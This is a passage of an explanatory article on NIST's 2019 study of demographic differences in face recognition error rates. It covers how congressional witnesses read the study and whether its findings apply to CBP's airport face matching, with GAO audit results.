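# NISTIR 8280 in Congress and federal agency policy on face recognition

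## What did NISTIR 8280 measure, and what did it find?

Face recognition software compares photographs of faces to judge whether they show the same person. US government agencies use it to check travellers, to catch people who apply for a visa twice under different names, and to search police mugshots. In the second half of the 2010s, researchers began to ask whether the software makes more mistakes with some groups of people than with others. Much of the public argument relied on studies from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in which two programs got the sex of black women wrong almost 35% of the time. Those programs guessed a person's sex from a single photo, which is a different task from recognising a face. The academic tests of face recognition itself were small, and each covered only a handful of algorithms.

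The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the US Department of Commerce, ran a far larger test. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), usually called by its serial number, NISTIR 8280, measured how the error rates of face recognition differ by sex, age, and race or country of birth. NIST calls such a difference a demographic differential. FRVT is the agency's standing test of algorithms that developers submit. The report's meaning was soon disputed in Congress.

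### From photo to match

A face recognition algorithm first finds the face in a photo. A neural network, usually trained on photos of other people, then turns the face into a feature vector, a list of numbers that encodes what distinguishes it. To compare two photos, the software computes a similarity score from their vectors. The photos count as a match if the score is at or above a threshold. Each vendor scales its scores differently, so the tests used a threshold of about 1.38 for one algorithm and about 37.8 for another.

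A false positive occurs when photos of two different people score at or above the threshold, T. A false negative occurs when two photos of the same person score below it. The false match rate is the proportion of different-person pairs that score at or above T, and the false negative rate is the proportion of same-person pairs that score below T. Raising T lowers the false match rate and raises the false negative rate.

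Almost every operator sets one threshold for everybody, so group differences in scores become group differences in errors. In a hypothetical example, an algorithm has a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 for group A and 1 in 100 for group B at the same threshold. In 100,000 comparisons of different people, it would produce 10 false matches if the people belong to group A and 1,000 if they belong to group B. The operator could raise the threshold until group B also has only 10, but the software would then reject more genuine users in both groups.

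The consequences of an error depend on the task. One-to-one verification compares a face with a single claimed identity, as when someone unlocks a phone. A false negative is a nuisance that a second try often fixes, but a false positive lets an impostor in. One-to-many identification searches for a face in a gallery, the stored records of many people. A false positive in this search can attach the wrong name to an innocent person and lead to a false accusation or detention, while a false negative lets a visa fraudster go unnoticed.

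### The photographs and the algorithms

Grother and colleagues ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from four government collections, each used in a different part of the study.

| Photo set | Image quality | Label for race or origin | Main use in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| US police mugshots | High | Race | One-to-one errors by race and sex; all one-to-many searches |
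| Applications for immigration benefits | High | Country of birth | One-to-one false positives by country, sex and age |
| Visa applications | High | Country of birth | One-to-one false positives by age, including small children |
| Border crossings | Lower, because officers have little time | Country of birth | One-to-one false negatives, against application photos |

Only the mugshots had race labels. For the other sets, NISTIR 8280 used country of birth as a proxy for race, limited to 24 countries in seven regions that have seen little long-distance immigration. This proxy is reasonable for people born in Poland or Vietnam, but it provides little information about groups such as Americans of Vietnamese descent.

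The false match rates also depended on how the researchers paired people. Testers had often estimated these rates by comparing strangers at random, such as a young Polish man and an elderly Kenyan woman, but real impostors would pick a passport from someone of their own sex, age and origin. When Grother and colleagues paired people that way, the false match rate within each country rose more than tenfold. In their largest experiment, they ran 126 one-to-one algorithms on 195 billion comparisons of different people, using thresholds they had set beforehand on mugshots to give 3 false matches in 100,000. In the mugshot experiment by race, they set each threshold to give exactly 1 false match in 10,000 among white men, so every other group's rate can be read as a multiple of the rate for white men.

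### False positives: factors of 10 to 100

The main finding was that false positive rates in one-to-one comparisons often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. In the application photos, the rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, somewhat lower for South Asians and Central Americans, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. When one of the more accurate algorithms compared people of the same sex and country, its false match rate was 0.000046 for Polish faces and 0.0024 for Vietnamese faces, about 50 times higher. Rates for East Africans were often about 100 times the Eastern European baseline, which Grother and colleagues compare to using a two-digit PIN instead of the usual four-digit one.

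Almost every algorithm had its highest rate on Somali faces. The researchers suspected that photos were mislabelled or that the sample was too small, but they checked and rejected both explanations. Most of the Somali women in the photos wore a headdress that covered their hair and ears, but this does not fully explain the effect, which also appeared in the men, who did not wear one.

In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest false match rates. With the same algorithm as in the Polish and Vietnamese comparison, American Indian women had 68 times the rate of white men, and American Indian men had 47 times. Asian and black women had roughly ten times the rate of white men. Sex mattered less than race. For most algorithms and photo sets, women had two to five times as many false positives as men. False positives also varied with age, with the largest increases among the oldest adults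 and the youngest children.

Some algorithms from Chinese developers, including Megvii, Dahua and Yitu, did not follow this pattern. They gave low false positive rates on East Asian faces, in some cases lower than on white faces. One Yitu algorithm, among the most accurate in the test, also reduced the gap for West Africans. The high rates are therefore avoidable. Training data is the obvious explanation, since developers in China presumably train on many Chinese faces, but the evidence is weak. Alphaface, Deepglint and Sensetime are also Chinese developers, and their algorithms showed the usual higher rates across East Asia. The few algorithms that NIST attributed to developers in India and Bangladesh did not do better on South Asian faces.

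### False negatives: usually less than a factor of 3

False negative rates differed much less between groups, usually by a factor below 3. They varied more between algorithms, from under 0.5% for the best to over 10% for poor ones. On the harder task of matching border photos to application photos, the best algorithm's false negative rate was below 1% for nearly every group. The exceptions were Liberian and Somali women under 45, at less than 1.4%.

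The racial groups with the most false negatives differed between photo sets. In mugshots, Asian and American Indian people had the most and black people had the fewest. In the border crossing photos, people from Africa and the Caribbean had the most, especially older people. Grother and colleagues attributed the reversal to image quality. Police take mugshots to a standard meant to work for both dark and light skin, whereas the border photos often showed dark-skinned travellers underexposed against bright background lighting. They also warned that the mugshot result might have nothing to do with race, because the time between two photos strongly affects false negatives and they had not yet analysed it. Women often had somewhat more false negatives than men, but among people from Kenya, Nigeria and Jamaica, men had more.

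In the mugshot collection, Black Americans had the lowest false negative rates but elevated false positive rates. A single word such as "accuracy" is therefore misleading here, since the software seems to work best on Black faces if a reader sees only the false negative rates, and badly if they see only the false positive rates. Grother and colleagues complain that most reporting, including academic papers, doesn't specify which error it means.

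### The one-to-many exception

*New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) reprinted NIST's press release, which highlighted higher rates of false positives for African American women in one-to-many matching, the kind used for searches. The release added that this did not hold for every algorithm, and that the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate.

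Searches can differ from one-to-one comparisons. In the simplest kind of search, the software compares the new photo with each of the N people in the gallery and sorts the results. The chance of a false positive per search is roughly N times the false match rate, so an operator with a million people in the gallery who will accept one false alarm in 100 searches needs a false match rate of 1 in 100 million. A technical note by NIST (2022) extends this calculation to mixed galleries by multiplying the number of people in each group by the false match rate between that group and the person searched for, then adding the products. Under this model, a person from a group with a high false match rate is most likely to be falsely matched in a gallery full of people from the same group.

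Some algorithms do not follow the model. NISTIR 8280 reports that several developers supplied one-to-many algorithms with "undetectable" false positive differentials. These include the French firm Idemia and the Japanese company NEC, whose NEC-3 was on many measures the most accurate algorithm tested. Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and RealNetworks also supplied algorithms with "stable" false positive rates. For all of these algorithms, the rate hardly depended on the size of the gallery. A gallery gives developers information that a single pair of photos does not, but the report does not explain the method and instead refers to a public presentation by Idemia.

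The exception rests on a narrow base. Every one-to-many test in the study used US mugshots. NIST's *Annex 16* (2019) holds the error rates for each algorithm and NIST's *Annex 17* (2019) the similarity scores, and the main report lists mugshots as the only photo set behind either. For the error rates, the researchers built three galleries of people aged 20 to 40:

- 800,000 white men and 800,000 white women
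- 500,000 black men and 500,000 black women
- 800,000 black men and 800,000 white men

NISTIR 8280 reports searches of each gallery for people who were in it and for people who were not. With many algorithms, black women had about ten times as many false positives as black men at the same threshold. With Idemia's, the rates for the paired groups were close.

In the search tests, the only evidence on Asian faces comes from similarity scores. NISTIR 8280 plots the median score of the candidates returned when the person searched for was not in the gallery, for Asian, black and white men and women. The medians for Idemia's algorithm were nearly uniform across the six groups, but those for an algorithm from the Russian company NtechLab were not. These medians are weaker evidence than error rates because they describe typical searches, while false positives at a strict threshold come from searches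 that return unusually high scores.

Neither comparison includes American Indians, who had the highest one-to-one false match rates in the same mugshots. The error rates also leave out children and everyone over 40, and no one-to-many test used visa, application or border photos or grouped people by country of birth. So the study gives good evidence that a search algorithm can produce similar false positive rates for young black and white adults in well-lit portraits. It doesn't show whether the same is true for other people and other cameras, which matters because US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) matches travellers with an NEC algorithm.

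False positive differentials of this kind hardly matter for one common police use. An investigator with a photo of a suspect may set the threshold to zero and ask for, say, the 50 most similar faces. The software will return 50 faces whoever the suspect is, so every search for someone outside the gallery produces false candidates, and the result depends entirely on the person who reviews the list.

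### What the study left out

NISTIR 8280 did not investigate the causes of the demographic gaps in error rates. It did not relate errors to skin tone or any other facial feature, or retrain algorithms to see whether the gaps would close. It also did not study cameras or how people interact with them, and it used no images from the internet or surveillance video. It did not test how well human reviewers check the software's candidates, although it cites evidence that reviewers' performance varies widely and that the race and sex of both the reviewer and the person photographed can affect it.

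NISTIR 8280 tested algorithms rather than deployed systems. Developers submitted prototypes that they did not necessarily sell, and a working system adds its own camera, threshold, gallery and staff. The report does not average results across algorithms, because an agency normally uses only one. It compares such an average to the mean temperature of Montreal and Miami. It advises anyone running a system to know its algorithm and, preferably, to test that algorithm on the system's own images.

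NISTIR 8280 sets no limit on how large a differential is acceptable. Grother and colleagues note that nobody had formally specified a tolerable level for any biometric application, and that any such standard would have to weigh consequences that vary greatly by use. For example, a hundredfold gap in a very small error rate may do little harm when controlling entry to a gym but a great deal in a search for deportees.

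### NIST's later measurements

The 2019 figures describe algorithms that developers had submitted by then. In 2022 NIST followed up with a report on how to summarise demographic differentials in a single number. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, an article on the report's draft, reported that differentials had shrunk as developers worked on them, but that it was hard to measure by how much.

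The ratio of the worst group's error rate to the best group's can be a misleading summary of demographic differences. If an algorithm makes almost no errors on its best group, the ratio will be very large even when the worst group's rate is low, and an algorithm that is mediocre for everyone can look fairer. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the agency's current results page (FRVT is now the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, or FRTE), therefore gives several measures. For each one-to-one algorithm, it lists the lowest and highest false match rates among 50 groups, one for each combination of region (five), age band (five) and sex (two). It also lists the ratio between those two rates, the ratio of the worst rate to two kinds of average, and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality better known from income statistics. Separate columns compare East Africa, East Asia and South Asia with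 Eastern Europe, women with men, and people over 65 with those aged 20 to 35.

NIST last updated those tables in March 2025. They rank individual algorithms, so no single current figure replaces "10 to beyond 100"; each algorithm has its own. The tables cover only one-to-one algorithms. NIST notes that the results also apply to searches that work as a series of one-to-one comparisons, but that other search algorithms need separate one-to-many tests. The algorithms behind the 2019 exception appear to be among those that need separate tests.

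## How did members of Congress and NIST's witness read the report?

Members of Congress questioned Charles Romine, the director of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, about the study at a hearing on 10 July 2019, five months before NIST published it (transcript in House Committee on Homeland Security, *About Face*, 2020). He also testified for NIST at two hearings soon after publication.

In his written statement in July, Romine promised a report on police mugshots by the autumn. The study NIST eventually published was broader. The committee's chairman, Bennie Thompson, a Democrat from Mississippi, asked whether the software misidentified women and dark-skinned people more often than others. Romine answered that age, race and sex all had effects, and that NIST was still quantifying them. When Thompson repeated the question, Romine said yes.

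Two Republicans asked about accuracy. Romine told Michael McCaul of Texas that the best search algorithms had extremely low false negative rates and were about 99.7% accurate. John Katko of New York doubted that the figure held for everyone, such as a darker-skinned woman, and Romine agreed. Neither man asked about false positives, where the study later found its largest gaps. Katko turned out to be at least partly wrong about false negatives, since black people had the lowest rates in one-to-one comparisons of mugshots. Romine also told him that performance would probably never be identical for every age, race and sex, and that NIST wanted to know exactly how much it differed.

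### Maloney's questions in January 2020

NIST published the study on 19 December 2019, and less than four weeks later Romine explained it to another committee. The House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Facial Recognition Technology (Part III)* (2020) is the transcript of that hearing, which was on commercial uses of the technology. The chairwoman, Carolyn Maloney, a Democrat from New York, said that commercial algorithms misidentified racial minorities, women, children and elderly people at substantially higher rates. She took this as evidence that the technology was "not ready for primetime". Her summary was fair for false positives if limited to most algorithms, a qualification Romine added whenever she asked him to confirm it.

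Maloney quoted the finding that false positive rates often vary by factors of 10 to beyond 100, and asked how much higher they were for people of colour. Romine said 10 to 100 times the rate for white faces, with some of the algorithms. When she asked about women, he said the difference was similar, accepted her figure of "ten to 100", and offered to get back to her with the exact number. With most algorithms, women had two to five times as many false positives as men, much lower than the range he had accepted.

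Romine again said "on the order of 10 to 100" for black women. In the mugshots, one of the more accurate one-to-one algorithms gave black women about ten times the rate of white men, the bottom of that range. The factor of 100 came mainly from comparing the rates for people born in East Africa and people born in Eastern Europe.

Romine was more careful in his opening statement. He separated the two kinds of error and the two tasks, and warned that algorithms perform differently. Still, two of his generalisations went further than the data. He said that algorithms developed in Asia showed no dramatic difference in false positives between Asian and white faces, although one sentence earlier he had correctly limited this to "some algorithms". Several Chinese developers' algorithms had the usual high rates on East Asian faces. He also said that demographic effects are smaller with more accurate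 algorithms. That is reasonable to expect for the number of errors, but the ratio between groups can stay large. One of the more accurate algorithms had about 50 times as many false matches on Vietnamese faces as on Polish ones.

Some members applied the study to software that NIST had not tested. Deb Haaland, a Democrat from New Mexico, cited it when warning about programs that score job applicants on their facial movements, tone of voice and choice of words.

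### One set of results, four conclusions

Four other witnesses testified that day. Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute at New York University, told the committee that NIST had found some systems to be "100 times less accurate" on black and Asian faces than on white ones. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, said that the most accurate algorithms showed "little to no bias".

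Whittaker confused error rates with accuracy. If a false match rate rises from 0.01% to 1%, the software makes 100 times as many false matches, but the share of different-person pairs it gets right falls only from 99.99% to 99%.

Castro argued that because the best algorithms have error rates of about 0.01%, even a group with ten times as many errors has a rate of only 0.1%. These rates are reassuring for unlocking a phone, but much less so for a search that works as a series of one-to-one comparisons. In a gallery of 10,000 people, a false match rate of 0.01% produces about one false match per search, and a rate of 0.1% produces about ten. An operator would presumably raise the threshold to reduce these false matches, but the tenfold gap between groups could remain.

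Jake Parker of the Security Industry Association (SIA), a trade group whose members include face recognition developers, made a similar argument. He said that only four of the 116 one-to-one algorithms NIST ran on mugshots had a false match rate above 1% for any demographic group. But NIST set each algorithm's threshold to give 1 false match in 10,000 (0.01%) among white men, so a group at 1% has 100 times their rate. Parker's figure therefore means that, for nearly all the algorithms, no group's false match rate was more than 100 times that of white men, which is compatible with the finding he was playing down.

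Parker also told the committee that the industry had concentrated on reducing false negatives and, in light of the study, was now trying to make false positive rates more uniform across groups.

Brenda Leong, of the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, was the only one of the four to state both findings in one sentence, saying that some groups had outcomes 100 times worse but that the best systems had variations NIST called undetectable. She added that the tested algorithms do not have equal shares of the market, and that government agencies and large commercial customers overwhelmingly use the best ones. If so, counting how many of the 189 algorithms show a gap exaggerates the harm. But Leong gave no market figures, and Whittaker objected that the public has no record of which algorithms are used where, and no way to check whether laboratory results hold in a stadium or an amusement park.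 Whittaker's argument seems stronger on this point, since Romine also told members that NIST does not test systems in the field.

The witnesses' recommendations did not depend much on the report's numbers. Whittaker wanted to halt face recognition in sensitive settings and argued that accuracy would not make it safe. She worried that if a narrow technical standard became the only check, companies could use it to hide harm. Castro proposed accuracy standards for systems the government buys, as well as more testing by NIST. Leong wanted commercial users to obtain express consent, and Parker supported transparency rules but not a moratorium.

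### Would the accuracy problem expire?

Mark Meadows, a Republican from North Carolina, thought the discussion of error rates was a distraction. He said technology was moving so fast that false positives would disappear "within months". In a test by the American Civil Liberties Union, Amazon's software had matched Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat on the committee, and 27 other members of Congress to arrest photos. Meadows said he worried less that the software would misidentify Gomez than that it would identify him correctly and the government would misuse the result. He argued that Congress should make rules about use, because critics who object only to errors will have no argument once developers fix them.

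This argument persuaded members of both parties. Gerald Connolly of Virginia warned his fellow Democrats against constantly citing false identifications, and asked what they would say when the technology became 95% accurate. Rashida Tlaib, a Michigan Democrat who wanted to ban face recognition in federally funded housing, said Meadows was right and that it was not Congress's job to fix a commercial product. Glenn Grothman, a Wisconsin Republican, worried most about what a government could do with software that worked well, such as recording who attends a gun show or a church.

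Meadows's forecast was the weak part of the argument. Robin Kelly, a Democrat from Illinois, asked Romine how long it would take the technology to become almost always accurate for every group, and he replied that he could not predict the future. Another reason to doubt the forecast is that an operator can always lower the threshold and accept more false positives in return for fewer false negatives. Meadows partly made this point when he noted that the test that misidentified Gomez had used a threshold of 80%. More than five years later, NIST's tables still listed a best and a worst group for each one-to-one algorithm.

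The rest of the argument doesn't depend on the forecast. One can believe both that perfect face recognition would be dangerous and that imperfect face recognition harms the people it misidentifies. Gomez took roughly this position in his closing remarks and refused to choose between the two concerns. He expected the technology to keep improving, but said a false match is "a big deal" to the person who goes to jail or loses a job because of it.

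Kelly Armstrong, a North Dakota Republican and former defence lawyer, worried most about correct identifications but showed why rules about use also need data on errors. When a police dog wrongly signals that a car contains drugs, he said, the officer finds nothing, the driver leaves, and the mistake never enters the dog's record. He feared that police would lose track of false face matches in the same way.

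### Two headlines in February

The House Committee on Homeland Security returned to the subject on 6 February 2020. The transcript, the second part of the committee's *About Face* (2020), opens with Thompson's interpretation of the study. He said NIST had confirmed age, gender and racial bias and had found that "depending on the algorithm" the software misidentified African American and Asian American faces 10 to 100 times more than white faces. His printed statement refers to bias in "some" algorithms, but he omitted that word when he spoke.

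The figure was close to what Romine had told Maloney three weeks earlier. But Thompson left out that the figure described false positives in one-to-one comparisons, and that the largest ratios came from photos labelled by country of birth, which are weak evidence about Americans of African or Asian descent. He also left out American Indians, the group with the highest false positive rates in the mugshots.

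Thompson then turned to the roughly 2% of travellers whom CBP's system failed to match at airports, and said it might misidentify thousands of passengers. But these failures were false negatives, for which NIST had found much smaller differences between groups than for false positives. John Wagner, CBP's witness, told him that the system had found no match for these travellers and had not confused them with anyone else.

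The committee's senior Republican, Mike Rogers of Alabama, arrived late from the National Prayer Breakfast and missed Romine's testimony. He complained that within hours of publication the Democratic majority had tweeted that face recognition was "even more unreliable and racially biased than we feared". Rogers said the real headline was that NIST had found no statistically detectable race or gender bias in the algorithms that DHS was adopting. His printed statement adds that NIST did find significant bias in other algorithms, but he did not read that sentence aloud. By the end of his remarks, he was saying that the technology DHS uses "is not racially biased".

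NIST had made no finding about DHS's system. A few search algorithms had undetectable differentials, including one from NEC, CBP's supplier, but CBP was still running an earlier version. Error rates from mugshots of black and white adults under 41 also cannot show that no difference exists for an elderly Vietnamese woman at a boarding gate. Thompson had already pointed out that NIST did not test CBP's current algorithm. He meant this as a criticism of CBP, but it weakens both his and Rogers's use of the study, because an untested algorithm might have large or small differentials.

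Thompson added to the record a letter from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group. Rogers added an article from ITIF and a white paper that Parker had written for SIA. In the title of the ITIF article, Michael McLaughlin and Castro call the best algorithms "neither racist nor sexist". Parker's paper, *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, is more detailed, and some of it is a useful corrective. Parker correctly points out that the much-cited studies of black women's faces had tested software that guesses sex.

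The white paper is less reliable on the exception that mattered to Rogers. Parker counts six companies, including current suppliers to the FBI and CBP, whose search algorithms had undetectable differences in false positives. He seems to reach six by including four developers whose rates NIST called "stable". More importantly, the algorithm a company submits to NIST may not be the one it supplies to its customer.

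Parker also questioned the very high false match rates for Somalis. One accurate algorithm had a rate of about 1% on Somali faces and 0.07% on faces from neighbouring Ethiopia. He suggested that mislabelled photos or different camera conditions might explain the gap. It was reasonable to ask about camera conditions, but Grother and colleagues had already ruled out mislabelling.

### Romine's answers

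Romine spent much of the February hearing explaining which algorithms he was talking about. Before Rogers arrived, Thompson asked whether NIST reviewed existing technology or the next generation that CBP would use. Romine said he did not know, because vendors submit the algorithms and NIST cannot tell whether they are identical to those in use.

Rogers asked whether it was inaccurate to say that there was no statistical evidence of racial bias. Romine answered that the bias was undetectable in the highest-performing algorithms for one-to-many matching. When Rogers asked what "undetectable" meant, Romine began a definition, broke off, and said that having absolutely zero false positives is a big challenge. Rogers then asked whether NIST had tested the NEC algorithm that DHS was using. Romine said that NIST had tested algorithms from NEC, but that CBP and NEC would have to attest that one of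 them was the one DHS used.

Thompson then asked Romine to be clear about African Americans and Asians. Romine said that NIST saw no statistically significant effect for them in the best one-to-many algorithms, but did see effects in one-to-one algorithms. His claim about one-to-many algorithms was too strong for Asian faces, because the one-to-many tests had produced only typical similarity scores for Asian people, not error rates. His written statement was better supported, since it claimed similar false positive rates only for women, African Americans and African American women.

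Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, said she had found the testimony hard to follow and asked again. Romine told her that most of the one-to-many algorithms show the differences, but the highest-performing ones do not. Slotkin summed this up as "some do and some do not". A moment later she referred to what seemed to be a small number of programs with problems, though Romine had said it was most of them.

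Clay Higgins, a Republican from Louisiana, tried to get NIST's endorsement of CBP's system. Romine agreed that the top algorithms had significantly lower error rates than others, but said he had no way to verify that federal law enforcement agencies were using them. When Higgins suggested that he would at least confirm this for CBP, Romine replied, "I did not say that." The transcript then attributes to Romine a statement, evidently Wagner's, that "we" use a high-performing vendor and will upgrade the next month, which makes it look as if NIST's witness vouched for CBP.

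In the last of these exchanges, Donald Payne, a New Jersey Democrat who kept hearing about racial bias, asked whether the panel was telling him it did not exist. Romine said that it did exist in one-to-one algorithms and in most one-to-many algorithms, and that only a small set of one-to-many algorithms had undetectable differences. When Payne concluded that one-to-one matching had more of the problem, Romine added that many vendors in the one-to-many tests, including some of the best performers, had not entered the one-to-one tests. The contrast between the two tasks may therefore partly reflect which companies took part in each.

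Later in the hearing, Dan Crenshaw, a Republican from Texas, said CBP was using the best algorithms, with "almost no bias whatsoever in them". As far as he understood, the committee had established this that day.

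## Did the findings apply to CBP's face matching of travellers?

Federal law requires DHS to keep biometric records of foreign nationals who enter and leave the United States, partly to find people who overstay their visas. DHS has collected biometrics from arriving travellers at all ports since December 2006. Collecting them on departure, known as biometric exit, proved harder. DHS tried fingerprint kiosks in airports from 2004 to 2007 and mobile devices at departure gates in 2009, and concluded that adding a new government step to boarding was impractical. CBP took over the task in 2013 and settled on face recognition, which could replace a check that gate agents already made by eye.

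### From passenger list to boarding gate

CBP's matching system is the Traveler Verification Service (TVS). Gambler (2022) describes it in *Facial Recognition Technology*, testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Before a flight, the airline sends CBP its passenger list. TVS searches DHS databases for photos of the passengers and puts the photos in a gallery. They come from passports, visas, earlier border inspections and other encounters with DHS. At the gate, a camera bought by the airline or airport takes a live photo and sends it to TVS, which compares it with the gallery and returns a match or no match.

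A match lets the passenger board. For a foreign national, it also changes the departure record from "reported" by the airline to "confirmed". If there is no match, the passenger can try again or the gate agent can check the passport by hand.

At boarding, CBP's Traveler Verification Service (TVS) usually runs a one-to-many search, but in a gallery of a few hundred people. TVS can also compare a traveller with a single passport photo, for example when CBP has no passenger list. That is one-to-one verification, the task in which NISTIR 8280 found its largest demographic differentials.

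Errors at the gate generally have milder consequences than errors in a police search. A false negative delays the passenger, and a foreign national whose departure therefore lacks biometric confirmation may later face an enquiry about overstaying. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7* (Grother, Hom and colleagues, 2021), a later NIST report on face recognition at boarding also known as NISTIR 8381, describes several ways false positives can happen. The software may mistake one passenger for another on the same flight, and the second may then fail to match when they board. It may also match someone who isn't on the flight, such as a person at the wrong gate. At worst, such a match could let a stowaway board, or record the departure of a visitor who is still in the country.

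### Wagner's defence

John Wagner, a CBP official, told the House Committee on Homeland Security in February 2020 that he was confident NIST's report corroborated CBP's own results. CBP used an algorithm from NEC, and the NEC algorithm that NIST tested ranked first or second in most categories. CBP also searched very small galleries of high-quality photos. Its match rate was 97 to 98%, its operational data showed no measurable difference between demographic groups, and Wagner knew of no false positives.

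Wagner added that people who compare faces are not perfect either. They get tired, he said, and may have racial and gender biases they don't realise they have. This is a reasonable point, but he gave no figures comparing gate agents with TVS.

The argument about small galleries is partly right. If a search works as a series of one-to-one comparisons, each with a false match rate of 1 in a million, the chance of wrongly matching a stranger is about 1 in 2,400 for a gallery of 420 people on a flight, but 63% for a gallery of a million.

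However, a small gallery leaves the ratio of false match rates between groups about the same. Flights are also less mixed than a random sample of travellers. A flight to Japan has more East Asian passengers than a flight to Nigeria, so people from a group with a high false match rate would often be compared with many others from the same group, which produces the most false matches. A small gallery may also do little to reduce false positives in CBP's software, because NEC-3's false positive rate hardly depended on gallery size. If CBP's version behaved the same way, the main benefit of a small gallery would be fewer false negatives.

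The match rate also reflects false negatives, for which NIST had found much smaller gaps between groups. Congress could learn almost nothing from it about how often TVS would accept the wrong person.

Wagner's weakest claim, made in his written statement, was that CBP used one of the 189 algorithms NIST had evaluated. GAO's *Facial Recognition* (2020), an audit published that September, confirms that CBP was not yet doing so. CBP officials told the auditors that they had upgraded to a tested algorithm at the end of March 2020, almost two months after the hearing.

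Wagner acknowledged that NIST had not tested CBP's operation, which used its own cameras, lighting and galleries. He also could not say how many photos failed CBP's quality standard, so nobody could tell from his testimony how many travellers the match rate left out. He promised that CBP would give NIST data "in the upcoming weeks" for an independent analysis that would cover the effects of demographics and image quality, among other things.

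Peter Mina, of the DHS Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, was more cautious at the same hearing. He said accuracy depended on lighting, photo quality and the people using the system as well as the algorithm. His office had advised CBP on how to treat travellers with religious headwear, religious objections to photography, or disabilities that make them hard to photograph.

### What GAO's audit added

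The audit gave Congress the results of a formal test of biometric exit. A CBP test unit observed boarding at airports in Detroit, New York and Orlando in May and June 2019, and calculated error rates from several months of operational data. GAO reviewed the method and judged the accuracy results reliable.

| Measure | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Travellers correctly matched, among those with a captured photo | At least 90% | 98% |
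| Travellers wrongly matched | Below 0.1% | 0.0092% |
| Eligible travellers photographed (capture rate) | At least 97% | About 80% |

Together, the first and third rows show what share of departures the system confirms. If cameras capture 80 of every 100 eligible travellers and TVS matches 98% of those, the system confirms about 78 departures (0.80 × 0.98 = 0.784). For the other 22 or so, the government has only the airline's record, as it did before.

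Thompson had also objected at the hearing that CBP's match rate left out people whom the cameras failed to capture. He suggested lighting and skin tone as reasons for the failures. In the test, people were missed for other reasons: cameras broke down, systems at some gates were configured incorrectly, and airline agents let families and wheelchair users skip the camera to speed up boarding. Height seems to matter as well. A NIST author who visited five airports in June 2019 saw children standing on tiptoe to reach a camera more than five feet above the floor. GAO gives no capture rates by group, so an effect of skin tone can't be ruled out.

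Some flights also fell well below the average. GAO's staff watched five flights board, and on one of them TVS could not match about 25% of the travellers, even after repeated attempts. CBP blamed the cameras and lighting at the gate. NIST had attributed the higher false negative rates of African and Caribbean travellers to underexposed border photos, so bad lighting could well affect some groups more than others. CBP was reviewing only two random flights per airport per week, so a problem like this could have lasted for days or weeks before anyone noticed.

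CBP measured the 0.0092% rate by searching for more than 600,000 travellers in the gallery of a different flight, where every match had to be wrong. The rate equals about 92 wrong matches per million such searches, or roughly 55 in the whole test. It doesn't mean that TVS misidentifies 92 of every million ordinary passengers, because most of them have their own photo in the gallery, and that photo will usually get the highest score.

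Since these wrong matches came from a deliberate test, they don't contradict Wagner's statement that he knew of no false positives. But NIST's author had seen false positives in operation during the visits in June 2019, eight months before the hearing. The system matched passengers to the wrong identity, and it matched airline staff to passengers after a camera photographed the staff by accident.

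An overall false positive rate also does not show how the errors are distributed among travellers. Suppose one traveller in ten belongs to a group with ten times the false positive rate of everyone else. An overall rate of 92 per million would then consist of about 48 per million for the majority and 484 per million for the smaller group. The smaller group would have more than half of all the false positives, and the system would still easily meet CBP's requirement, which allowed up to 1,000 per million.

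CBP officials told GAO that an internal analysis had found a "negligible" effect of demographics on matching accuracy. They also said the analysis was limited because CBP has data on travellers' age, sex and nationality but not on race or ethnicity. Nationality can serve as a proxy for race or ethnicity among some foreign visitors, much like country of birth in NIST's study, but it can't reveal a difference between black and white Americans. In his written statement, Wagner said there was no measurable difference "based on demographic factors" and did not mention this limit.

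In its summary of NISTIR 8280, GAO correctly warns that the one-to-many tests used only arrest photos. But it says that false positive rates were "10 to 100 times less accurate" for some groups, which confuses error rates with accuracy, as Whittaker had done in January. It also says that six developers had uniform results across groups, the same number as in Parker's white paper.

### Five recommendations, none about demographics

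GAO recommended that CBP complete its privacy notices, post signs wherever it uses face recognition, audit its partners' handling of personal data, meet the photo capture requirement, and set up alerts for poor performance. DHS agreed to all five. GAO did not recommend that CBP measure or publish error rates by group, probably because it expected NIST to do that work.

GAO has since closed four of the recommendations as implemented. It closed the one on photo capture as not implemented, because CBP dropped the requirement instead of meeting it. CBP argued that it had set the 97% goal when it might still have run the cameras itself, and that it could neither make airlines photograph everyone nor put an officer at every gate. DHS approved the revised requirements in November 2022. Dropping the requirement is understandable for a voluntary programme, but it removed the target that had revealed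 the gap between the 98% match rate and the 78% of departures confirmed.

The audit also shows that the deployment decision depended little on NIST's work. In December 2019, the month NISTIR 8280 came out, the DHS director of test and evaluation found that biometric exit brought no clear, measurable benefit to CBP's existing airport operations. He would normally have called such a programme ineffective, but because it could improve departure records, he created a new category for it, "potential to be operationally effective". DHS leaders approved full deployment to airports that same month, before NIST had done its promised test. By July 2022, according to Gambler, CBP had deployed the technology for arrivals at every international airport and for departures at 32 airports, six of which were no longer using it.

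### NIST's simulated flights

CBP and NIST had signed an agreement for the test in December 2018. NIST was to assess whether the accuracy of TVS differed by age, sex or ethnicity, and to advise CBP on algorithms, thresholds and galleries. It planned to finish in spring 2020, but the pandemic delayed the work. NISTIR 8381 came out in July 2021.

For that report, Grother and colleagues simulated 567 departing flights. Each had a gallery of 420 people with travel documents from the same region of the world, such as East Asia or South America. The gallery photos came from earlier arrivals at US airports. The researchers searched the galleries with more than 120,000 photos of departing travellers, taken between 2018 and April 2019. They tested 29 algorithms and set each one's threshold so that about 1 in 3,333 searches for someone outside the gallery would return a false match.

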